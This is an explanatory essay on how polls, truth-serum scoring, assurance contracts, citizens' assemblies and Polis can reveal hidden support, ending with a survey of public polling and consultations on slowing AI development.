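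| Answer | Score if support is 60% | Score if support is 20% | Average score a supporter expects | Average score an opponent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| Against | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Supporters and opponents both expect to do better by answering truthfully, because supporters expect more support than the group as a whole predicts.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, and paying people according to their Bayesian Truth Serum scores made their answers more honest. But a small payment is unlikely to persuade someone to answer honestly if they fear losing their job, and most participants would have to take the organisers' word that honest answers earn more.

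### Answers more popular than people predicted

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to find correct answers to factual questions. Its rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect almost everyone to agree, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. If 60% say Philadelphia is the capital and the average prediction is 75%, then "no" has 40% support against a predicted 25%, so the rule correctly selects "no". Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

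Questions about what people want may have no correct answer. For these, the rule shows which options have more support than people thought. If the hundred voters in the earlier example predicted on average that 15 of them would like L best, L's 34 first choices would make it surprisingly popular. But L would still lose a two-way vote against either rival, so the surprise is a reason to take L seriously but not to declare it the winner.

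Respondents can also manipulate the method. If supporters of L agree to predict that nobody else supports it, they lower the average prediction and make L's actual total look more surprising. The truth serum penalizes this by scoring predictions for accuracy.

### Straw polls that build on each other

A group can also correct mistaken beliefs by holding an anonymous straw poll before the vote that counts. If the ten committee members answered sincerely, the poll would record ten votes at once without anyone having to speak first, and members would then know the real level of support. If they answered aloud in turn, each person would again be waiting for the others.

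Repeated polls can also make hidden support harder to find. Suppose that in a first poll 20 of L's 34 supporters name M because they plan to vote for M. The published total for L is then 14, some of those 14 lose hope, and even fewer name L in the next poll. Something similar happened in the Bonn experiment, where the first few plurality votes settled most groups' choice. It therefore helps to ask first which option people like best, whatever its chances, then publish the answers, and only then ask how people intend to vote.

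### Pledges that bind only if others join

Conditional pledges let people support an option without relying on guesses about others. Suppose each of the ten committee members privately tells the secretary how many allies they need. The secretary then finds the largest group in which everyone's condition holds. All ten qualify, because each would have nine allies, and the secretary can announce all the names together. The method also works in the committee where the chain stopped at two speakers. People, companies and governments that would back slower AI development only if others did too could use it as well.

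When the pledge involves money, economists call the arrangement an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use it when they return donations to projects that miss their target. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that must build a dike to hold back a flood. A person may refuse to help because they expect others to build it anyway, or because they expect others not to help and the work to be wasted. Even someone who would never take advantage of their neighbours does not want to waste effort on a project that will fail. A promise to start only if enough people sign up removes the worry about wasted effort.

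Guaranteeing refunds if a project fails does not remove pessimism entirely. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, people who expect the others to stay at home will stay at home too, and the project will fail as they expected. Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus for everyone who signs if the project fails. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives an example with ten people and a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of them. The project goes ahead only if all ten pay $80. If anyone refuses, those who agreed get their money back plus $5.

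| What a person does | Gain if at least one other person refuses | Gain if all nine others agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $80 with no contract | −$80 | $20 |
| Signs a plain assurance contract | $0 | $20 |
| Signs a dominant assurance contract | $5 | $20 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 |

With the bonus, signing is better than refusing whatever the others do. Someone who expects the project to fail signs to collect the $5, and if everyone reasons this way, the project succeeds. The organiser risks at most $45, because the contract fails only if someone refuses. Tabarrok cites a laboratory experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the funding of shared projects.

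The result depends on knowing that each person values the project at more than $80, and on needing all ten. If eight people were enough, each could hope to be one of the two who benefit without paying. Success is also less certain when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the project. Tabarrok works out one case in which costs are negligible, values are spread evenly from zero to a maximum, and the organiser maximises profit. The contract then succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts will rarely raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who value a project highly enough.

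The bonus also makes signatures a less reliable record of support. Someone who sees no value in the project gains $5 if it fails and loses $80 if it succeeds, so they can expect to gain by signing if they think its chance of success is below about 6%. A plain assurance contract gives them no reason to sign. With the bonus, the less likely a project seems to succeed, the more of its signatures may come from people who don't want it.

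### The popular-vote compact

American states have been making a conditional pledge of this kind since 2007. In presidential elections, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so the candidate with the most votes nationwide can lose, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, member states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once members hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

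A state that gave its electoral votes to the national popular vote winner on its own would sometimes help a candidate its voters had rejected, with no assurance that the national winner would become president. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact lets legislators support the reform without taking that risk, because it takes effect only when its members hold a majority of electoral votes. Electoral Vote Map's *What Is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact?* (2019) lists 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, from Maryland in 2007 to Virginia in 2026. Together they hold 222 electoral votes. Every attempt to abolish the Electoral College by constitutional amendment has failed.

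The remaining 48 votes seemed more attainable after November 2026, when Democrats won full control of five more state governments. National Popular Vote (2026), the group that campaigns for the compact, points out that Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin together have 61 votes. Unless other states join, at least four of these five must, including both Michigan and Pennsylvania. For the compact to affect the 2028 election, the last state's law would need to be in effect by early May of that year.

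The compact's 222 electoral votes measure support in state governments, not among voters, and some are weaker evidence of that support than others. Maryland's legislators knew in 2007 that their decision might never take effect, while those in the state that brings the total to 270 would be changing how the country elects its president. Opponents also have more reason to resist as the threshold gets closer. Fund (2026), in *Democrats’ Midterm Gains Could Trigger National Popular Vote Compact Before 2028*, reports that critics warn of constitutional challenges, disputes over election integrity and greater polarisation. The states still outside may therefore face a harder decision than early members did.

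### When pledges and publicity fail

Some pledges never reach their threshold. The compact has gone almost two decades without taking effect, and it could lose ground even if no member leaves. Electoral Vote Map estimates that population changes will cut the present members' electoral votes to 211 after the 2030 census. A public count may also discourage new supporters if, for example, only 80 of the required 1,000 people have signed. Organisers can hide the total until the pledge succeeds, but if the pledge then fails, its 80 supporters remain as isolated as before.

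Pledges can also be weak evidence of support. Signing a petition that probably won't reach its target commits the signer to almost nothing, so it attracts people who would not act if it did. The Saudi researchers avoided relying on words alone by making men give up a gift card to sign up their wives. Requiring a deposit with each pledge would be a similar test, but it would also put off poorer supporters and people whose support is genuine but mild.

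Publishing a majority view may create agreement as well as reveal it. Among the 65 men in the Riyadh experiment who opposed women working outside the home, about 11% of those not told the group's opinion signed up their wives, compared with about 22% of those who were told. With so few men, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, some men may have changed their minds, and others may have hidden their opposition to go along with the majority, which would also be preference falsification.

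Finally, a survey may find that an option is as weak as people thought. If 8% support it and the average guess was 10%, its supporters learn that they were right to expect defeat, and some who were still hoping will give up. A campaign therefore has a reason to publish its polls only when the results are encouraging. Readers can trust a result more if the organisers promised in advance to publish whatever they found.

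## Deliberation and options that politicians consider impossible

An anonymous poll can show how many people support an option today, if the poll lists it and people know enough to have a view. Organised deliberation tries to meet both conditions. Participants hear evidence, question experts and talk to one another before they vote, and many formats let them propose options that the organisers left out. They also learn what the others think, which can correct pluralistic ignorance. But discussion can change opinions as well as reveal them, so a high final vote doesn't by itself show that the support existed beforehand.

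### Assemblies, deliberative polls and Polis

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, broadly representative group, often about a hundred people, who study an issue over several meetings and then vote on recommendations. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have been held. Most advise a government, which can ignore the advice.

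A deliberative poll measures opinion before and after discussion. Organisers interview a random sample, send its members balanced briefing papers and invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants alternate between randomly assigned small groups and sessions in which they question competing experts. At the end they answer the original questions again. Some polls also have a control group that answers the same questions both times without attending. If support for a proposal rises by 20 points among participants and by 5 points in the control group, the weekend probably accounts for about 15 points.

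Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people online. The organiser writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. Taiwan used Polis in a consultation on how to regulate Uber, and in 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 people, alongside its national climate assembly.

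### How Polis finds agreement

Agreeing with one Polis statement takes nothing away from another, and the votes decide nothing directly, so participants have little reason to desert a long shot. The software then looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree:

1. It stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
2. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the answers vary most, and places each participant on a two-dimensional map.
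3. A method called k-means sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average position of its members, and repeating. The software tries between two and five groups and picks the number that separates people most cleanly.
4. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies these chances together. The product is the statement's "group-informed consensus".

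*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes such statements as ones that people both inside and outside any given group would probably approve. To keep a handful of votes from producing a chance of 0 or 1, the software adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who voted. Suppose a group of 80 and a group of 20 vote on three statements:

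| Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4 | 76% | 0.20 |
| 48 | 14 | 62% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 18 | 26% | 0.09 |

For the middle row, the calculation is 49/82 × 15/22 = 0.41. That statement ranks first, although fewer people agree with it than with the one above, because agreement from the large group alone is not enough. An unlikely option with a few committed supporters, like the one in the bottom row, still ranks low. Its support appears only in the results for the small group.

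The results depend heavily on how the software groups participants. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, warns that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recalculated the groups in 112 conversations from the final votes and found a different number of groups in 42, because Polis starts each update from the previous result. The software also always divides participants into at least two groups, even if opinion has no real divide.

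Polis can hide an unpopular statement before many people see it. When a conversation has too many statements to finish, the standard formula for choosing which to show gives a statement that ten people have all agreed with 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that ten people have all rejected. (Polis weighted statements equally until 2018, and did so again by mistake from March 2025 to July 2026.) In such conversations, the median participant answered only 15% of the available statements in a first session. Conveners also rejected about 45% of all the statements that participants submitted, and Polis does not tell participants when their statements are rejected.

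Agreement is also common on Polis. Gelauff found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author had more agreement than disagreement. A majority for a proposal there is therefore weaker evidence of support than a majority in a poll that makes people choose. *Probably Approximately Consensus*, a 2026 paper on finding common ground, warns that the most widely approved statements may be less relevant, and suggests looking for approval on the parts of a discussion that matter most to people.

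### What deliberative polls find

Deliberation could help a group choose even if its members still disagreed afterwards. Suppose a third of a group ranks three options in the order x, y, z, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third ranks them z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so no option beats both others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

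This cannot happen if the options can be placed on a single line, such as from cheap and dirty energy to clean and expensive energy, so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With three options, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle option last. This is true of the hundred voters in the earlier example, where nobody ranks M last. M is the favourite of the voter in the middle of the line, and it is the Condorcet winner.

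List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line, before and after nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. This share rose by 10 points on average. It rose by 13 points on ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention and by about zero on three prominent ones. The rise was larger among people who knew more at the end (15 points) than among those who knew less (5 points), which suggests that learning played a part.

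Participants agreed more about what the dispute was about, but usually not about the answer. The researchers' index of agreement on first choices fell on nine issues and rose on four. Yet the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13. The table shows how far some first choices moved, as shares of the people who named a single favourite:

| Issue | Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's head of state, 1999 | President appointed by parliament | 21% | 64% |
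| Electricity in Texas (SWEPCO, a utility company) | Conservation | 17% | 51% |
| Sharing property tax around New Haven, 2002 | Voluntary agreements between towns | 12% | 39% |
| British monarchy, 1996 | Keep it, with a more ordinary royal family | 65% | 65% |

The Texas figures should be interpreted cautiously because part of the change came from people who had previously been undecided between options. The number of participants with a single favourite rose from 149 to 224. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the local airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first, so each half acted as a control group for the other. Views on tax sharing became more orderly mostly or entirely during the discussion of it, so the briefing papers or the news are unlikely to have caused the change.

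Gibbard's theorem concerns procedures that must cope with any preferences, so it does not rule out a method that works only when preferences are single-peaked. If a group agrees on how the options are ordered along a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, each voter can name a favourite and the group can adopt the favourite of the voter in the middle. Hervé Moulin analysed this method in 1980. Among the hundred voters, the count would be L 34, M 21 and R 45. The 50th and 51st voters along the line both name M, so the compromise wins, and the count still includes all of L's supporters. Nobody gains by lying, since an L supporter who named R instead could only move the result further from L.

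An option that gains after deliberation can still lose among people who have not deliberated. Roughly two weeks after the Australian poll, about 55% of voters in a national referendum rejected the same proposal, a republic with a president appointed by parliament. Some opponents wanted a republic with an elected president, so the result does not show that 55% supported the monarchy.

### Ireland's assembly on abortion

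In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. The amendment, which became part of Article 40.3.3, gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. Politicians avoided the subject of abortion for decades. In 2016 the government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, and many people dismissed it as a way to delay a decision.

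Members spent five weekends on abortion. They heard 25 professionals and recordings of six women describing their experiences, and the assembly received about 13,000 public submissions. On 22 and 23 April 2017 they voted in secret. According to the Citizens' Assembly's record, each ballot depended on the result of the one before:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should Article 40.3.3 stay in full? | No, by 79 to 12 |
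| Should the country repeal it, or replace or amend it? | Replace or amend, by 50 to 39 |
| Should the new text let parliament make the law, or itself set out rules on abortion? | Let parliament make the law, by 51 to 38 |
| On which of 13 grounds should abortion be lawful? | A majority supported every ground |

The draft of the last ballot listed eight grounds for abortion. Members asked for more, including socio-economic reasons, which then received 72% support. Support for the other grounds ranged from 99%, for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, to 64%, for no restriction as to reasons.

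Politicians were surprised. The Irish Times' *Was Citizens' Assembly best way to deal with abortion question?* reported a consensus in parliament that the recommendations were too liberal for middle Ireland. Kate O'Connell, a government member of parliament, disagreed and said there was "very little" between the assembly's position and the country's. A backbencher from her party predicted in The Irish Times' *Assembly vote puts abortion issue back in politicians' hands* that a proposal with restrictions would pass the lower house and then lose the referendum. In September the prime minister, Leo Varadkar, said he didn't know whether the public would go as far as the assembly and that opinion polls suggested it would not, according to The Journal's *Taoiseach not sure public would back Citizens' Assembly's stance on abortion*. In January 2018 he was still worried that allowing abortion on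 request up to 12 weeks might be "a step too far", as The Irish Times' *Proposal to allow abortion up to 12 weeks* reported.

A committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, had by then narrowed the recommendations. It rejected socio-economic reasons as a separate ground for abortion and voted 17 to 4 against unrestricted abortion up to 22 weeks (Oireachtas, 2017). But it accepted unrestricted abortion up to 12 weeks and recommended removing the article.

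The government published its plan for a 12-week limit before the referendum of May 2018, which asked voters whether to let parliament regulate abortion by law. The amendment passed despite the forecast of defeat. According to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*, 1,429,981 people voted in favour and 723,632 against, or 66.4% to 33.6%, on a turnout of 64%.

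The assembly seems to have documented existing support more than it created new support. According to The Living Library's summary of *When Mini-Publics and Maxi-Publics Coincide*, David Farrell and colleagues found that most members favoured liberalisation from the start, though a fair number were undecided, and that the group then became more liberal. Laffoy told the committee that she had noticed no change in mood. The referendum does not show that the public supported every recommendation, because voters were asked only one question and politicians had already dropped the later time limit.

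### Recommendations that failed or shrank

*Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* describes Ireland as unique in that three successful referendums came out of such processes. Elsewhere, recommendations have often been rejected in a public vote or lost much of their content afterwards.

In 2004 British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly of 160 randomly selected residents whether the Canadian province should replace plurality voting. They recommended the single transferable vote, a form of ranked voting in districts with several seats, by 146 to 7. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported it, with majorities in 77 of 79 districts. But the government had required 60% across the province, so plurality voting stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%. The question had changed from a yes or no on the assembly's proposal to a choice between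 two named systems, and an organised campaign opposed the change, so it is hard to say how many people had changed their minds.

The government was the main obstacle to the French climate convention's proposals. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 randomly selected citizens worked out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149: a tax on dividends, a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament weakened others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law ended them only where it took less than two and a half. When the members met again that year, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for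 how it had treated their work.

The speed limit also shows that an assembly can support something that most of the public opposes. About 60% of the convention's members backed it, while polls found large majorities of the public against it. An assembly vote is therefore weak evidence of hidden public support unless a survey of the wider population or a referendum also finds that support.

### The closing ballot

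Assemblies usually end with a vote, and the voting rules affect what outsiders learn about minority proposals. Suppose an assembly has the same opinions as the hundred voters, and R is the existing policy.

| Closing rule | Result | What the record shows about L |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each change against R | M passes by 55 to 45; L fails | 42 in favour |
| The same votes, with a two-thirds threshold | Both changes fail, so R stays | 42 in favour |
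| Consensus, so that anyone can block a change | R stays | Possibly nothing, if the group drops L before a vote |
| Ranked ballot | R by elimination, M by two-way comparison | 34 first places, 8 second places |
| Approval ballot, marking everything preferred to R | M wins with 55 | 42 approvals |

L loses every time, but a consensus rule may leave no record of support for L. A supermajority threshold protects the existing policy, even against the compromise, as it did in British Columbia. Supporters of thresholds argue that a lasting change to a constitution or voting system should have broad support. An assembly can keep a threshold without hiding support for any option if it publishes every count.

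The Irish ballot kept the long shots visible by putting each ground to a separate vote, so a mark for one took nothing from another. Members could choose "never", a limit of 12 weeks, a limit of 22 weeks, no time limit or no opinion. The counts for abortion without restriction as to reasons, which Donegal Woman (2017) reported, were:

| Never | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 22 weeks | No time limit | No opinion |
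|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 25 | 23 | 4 | 6 |

More members marked "never" than any other single option, so it would have won a plurality vote. But the three time limits were labelled B1, B2 and B3 on the ballot paper and counted as versions of one answer, so the result was 52 to 29 in favour of some access. If members who answered "never" would prefer a shorter limit to a longer one, 12 weeks beats every alternative in a two-way vote, including 22 weeks by 54 to 27. Twelve weeks is also the middle member's choice when members are ordered by how much access they wanted, and it was the limit in the government's eventual plan.

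How officials count abstentions can also affect whether a proposal passes. The official 64% leaves out the six people with no opinion, and newDemocracy (2017) points out that including them lowers the figure to almost 60%. With a 60% threshold like British Columbia's, the proposal would have passed if they were left out but failed, at 59.8%, if they were included.

Voting in sequence can also hide which option members liked best. On the second ballot, 39 members voted for simple repeal. If all of them then voted to let parliament make the law, only 12 of that option's 51 votes came from other members, so it may have been the first choice of very few. It may also have been the first choice of most, and the totals don't show which. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, argues that the sequence made the vote to replace the article rather than repeal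 it confusing. A ranked ballot with all three options would have shown members' first choices.

The assembly used a much lower threshold for additional recommendations that members wrote themselves. The Journal reported that support from 15 to 20 members counted as consensus. Two ideas, including the decriminalisation of abortion, had support from roughly 10% of members and did not reach it, but Laffoy mentioned them anyway. An assembly can easily list minority proposals with their numbers, as she partly did.

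### Who frames the choice, who attends and who keeps quiet

Critics say that organisers can steer an assembly through the experts and options they choose. Duffy reported in *'Fair, balanced, impartial': Chair defends Citizens' Assembly at Oireachtas abortion committee* that Senator Rónán Mullen told the committee some of the Irish experts "were not neutral". Laffoy replied that the information had been neutral. The members' changes to the ballot support her side better than that assurance does, because they show that the organisers did not fully control the options. For a deliberative poll on democratic reform, the organisers asked both liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals, according to Democracy Journal. That makes a one-sided list less likely, but it can still leave out an idea that neither camp takes seriously, so participants need a way to add options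 early enough for the group to study them.

Self-selection is harder to deal with, because people who accept a random invitation may have more time or stronger views than those who refuse. Mattie McGrath, an independent member of the Irish parliament, complained that the assembly had no members from several counties. In *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, SPUC, a British group that opposes abortion, also objected that the assembly was unrepresentative. The close match between the assembly's vote and the referendum result answers much of this criticism, though luck may have helped. Even a perfectly random group of 81 voters has a margin of error of about ten points, so 64% could easily have been 55% or 74%. Organisers of deliberative polls interview people before inviting them, so they can compare those who attend with those who stay at home. Polis has no such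 check when anyone with the link can take part. It is useful for finding statements that different groups accept, but its percentages are not estimates of public support.

People in a group may also agree with the majority to avoid conflict. On some weekends, Irish members were slightly less sure that nobody had tried to dominate the discussion, according to IACL-AIDC Blog's *Symposium* (2018). The media left the room while members deliberated, and the final votes were secret. In deliberative polls, moderators try not to push people towards consensus. Agreement fell on most of the issues that List and colleagues studied, which suggests that conformity was not the main influence. That result covers whole samples, so it does not rule out pressure inside a particular small group.

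A secret final ballot cannot help a proposal that its supporters have already given up in open discussion. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which preceded the Citizens' Assembly, settled disputes about the ballot paper by calls from the floor and then, if anyone objected, by a show of hands, according to a note the Assembly made available to its members. Anyone who wanted an unpopular option on the paper had to say so in front of everyone. Organisers can avoid this by collecting proposals anonymously before discussion starts and holding a secret straw poll before removing any of them.

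## Asking the public about the pace of AI development

Pace measures are proposals to slow, halt or set conditions on the development of the most capable AI systems. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but most also expect companies to build superhuman AI. A consultation that asks people to pick a realistic policy may therefore understate support for pace measures, because people abandon options they think can't win. Polls may also overstate support if they ask for an opinion without mentioning any drawbacks.

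### What pollsters asked

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The interviews were about two weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress, so some people may have been repeating what they had heard in the news.

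Respondents can call the pace too fast without supporting any measure to change it. Other polls have questions closer to policy. The table includes results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI.

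| Pollster | Date and sample | What people could say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 US adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Support for slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters |
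| Axios and Harris | 2025, Americans | Companies should go slowly even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly even if they make mistakes | 77%, 23% |
| AIMS survey | 2023, US adults | The pace is too fast, fine or too slow, or not sure | 49%, 30%, 2.5%, 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | 2023, Americans | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72%, 8% |

The share of people who said AI development was too fast rose from 49% in 2023 to 64% in 2026, but much of the difference comes from the answers they could give. In 2023, 19% said they were uncertain, while in 2026 nearly everyone chose one of the three speeds. Among those who took a position in 2023, 60% said the pace was too fast.

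The Future of Life Institute's wording combines speed with regulation, so someone who wants strict rules and rapid progress has to accept or reject the two together. Wording also affects answers to broader questions. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and people split almost evenly. Pew asked whether people felt concerned or excited, and concern led by five to one. The newsletter argues that people had different things in mind when they heard "AI".

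### Does support survive a price?

Critics can fairly object that people lose nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down. The same people often want things they might lose in a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

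Older Americans show the tension most clearly. In June 2026, 56% of people aged 65 and over told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, compared with 26% of adults under 30. In another poll that year, 79% of those aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, more than in any other age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. If both samples represent the same population, at least 35% of older Americans hold both views, but neither poll made respondents choose between them.

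Axios and Harris mentioned delayed breakthroughs as a drawback of going slowly, and 77% still preferred the slow option. However, they also mentioned a drawback of speed, and they described the slow option as getting AI right the first time, which few people would oppose. In an older poll reported by TIME, a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead even when the question mentioned competition with China. But voters could choose only between racing without domestic regulation and not racing, so those who wanted speed with some rules had no good answer.

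These results suggest that support for slowing AI does not collapse when a question mentions a drawback, but they do not show how large a drawback people would accept. Pollsters could find out by telling randomly chosen groups about different drawbacks, for example that a measure would delay new medicines by one year or by five, or that a rival country would take the lead, and comparing the answers. Supporters of slower development would want pollsters to test the risks of going fast in a similar way.

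Support for faster development may also be larger than it looks. When the AI Policy Institute added detail to its 2023 question, the share who wanted to speed AI up rose from 8% to 15%, while the share who wanted to slow it down stayed at 72%. The extra support apparently came from people who had not chosen either side in the shorter version. Some enthusiasts may say that the pace is "about right" because companies are already giving them what they want. Others may keep quiet among colleagues who worry about their jobs. Organisers who use secret ballots and neutral wording to look for hidden support for a slowdown also have to accept any hidden support they find for faster development.

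### What people think others want

If people wrongly believe that few others want slower AI, publishing a poll might change how they behave. Pollsters seem to have gathered little evidence on whether people hold this mistaken belief. The results in the table all concern respondents' own views, not what they think others want.

The Future of Life Institute asked people what they expected to happen. Half of Americans thought that companies would develop expert-level AI, which matches human specialists, with minimal safeguards, and a majority thought that superhuman AI would arrive eventually. These are beliefs about viability. A person can know that most of their neighbours want a slowdown and still expect companies and governments to ignore them, so telling that person about the 64% would not correct any mistaken belief.

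People could easily misjudge one another's views on the pace of AI development, as the Gallup World Poll found they did on climate action in every country it surveyed. Americans also greatly underestimate one another's support for institutions that protect future generations, and correcting them raises support. But AI companies' leaders and newspapers have discussed a slowdown so much in 2026 that people could now underestimate support for one only slightly, or even overestimate it. Pollsters could measure the error with one extra question: "Out of 100 adults in this country, how many do you think would say that AI is developing too fast?" They should ask the same about "too slowly".

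People may also hold back because they think their opinion has no effect. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about democracy. When asked what kept them from having a say in community decisions, 48.7% chose "my view would not change anything" or its equivalent. The published findings include no question about the pace of AI. The project recruited participants online, and two-thirds were under 35. It warns that the results are not nationally representative.

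### Consultations that did not ask about pace

Organised deliberation could show whether people still support slower AI development after hearing expert evidence and argument, but most recent exercises covered other subjects. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The topics, listed in the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, came from a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide matters such as jobs, housing and health care, and did not include the pace of development. A month later, according to Stanford FSI, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists several American exercises, including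 a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah.

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 is more informative because its members chose their own issues. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva gathered 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days. The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers drew the members from those 177.

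The members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI and a levy on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses. None of the proposals would slow AI development, and one is for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. The members wrote in their preamble that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but the remedy they proposed was for politicians to act faster.

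This outcome could mean that few members wanted slower AI, or that some did but dropped the idea before anyone recorded it because they thought the matter was beyond Switzerland's control. The final report does not show which, because it omits the proposals that members dropped and the number who supported them. The survey beforehand had no question about pace either, though 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

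The 39 members who completed the exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI than they had held at the start. This is some evidence that learning about AI can reduce worry, though the main lecturer came from the AI centre that organised the assembly. But members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. People can also view AI favourably and still want it to arrive more slowly.

### A vote of a few dozen people in Oxford

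One consultation asked directly about the pace of AI development. In March 2026, participants at a conference on AI and community care at Rhodes House, Oxford, used Polis to vote on 20 statements, one of which called for slowing down on AI "until we better understand what it does to people". Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports that 64% agreed, 24% disagreed and 12% passed.

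Only 37 people voted on the statement, according to a second analysis of the same event, Civic AI's *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026), and 62% of them, or about 23 people, agreed. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 points. People who attend a conference on civic AI are not a random sample of the public, so the match with AP-NORC's 64% is a coincidence.

The opinion groups are even less reliable. In the first analysis, support for slowing down was 31% in one group, 79% in another and 100% in the third, a group of eight people whom the organisers call "Principled Sceptics". Nobody in that group who voted on the question wanted to offer families imperfect AI tools to help them care for a seriously ill relative. In the second analysis, the smallest group, of seven people, also supported slowing down unanimously, but everyone in it who voted on the tools wanted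 to offer them. The software had sorted the participants differently, a problem Gelauff also found in other Polis conversations.

Comparing responses to different statements is more useful. A statement supporting an independent British body with the power to shut down harmful AI systems drew 74% agreement and 9% disagreement. Some participants who would not slow AI in general would apparently stop particular systems. People cannot express that view if they see only the statement about slowing AI in general.

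### One question in six formats

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A government offers five policies:

- Faster: subsidies and lighter rules to speed up AI development.
- Unchanged: the present pace.
- Tests: mandatory safety tests and a waiting period before a company develops a much stronger system.
- Halt: an international halt that starts only when every leading AI country has agreed to it.
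- Ban: a permanent ban on systems more capable than today's.

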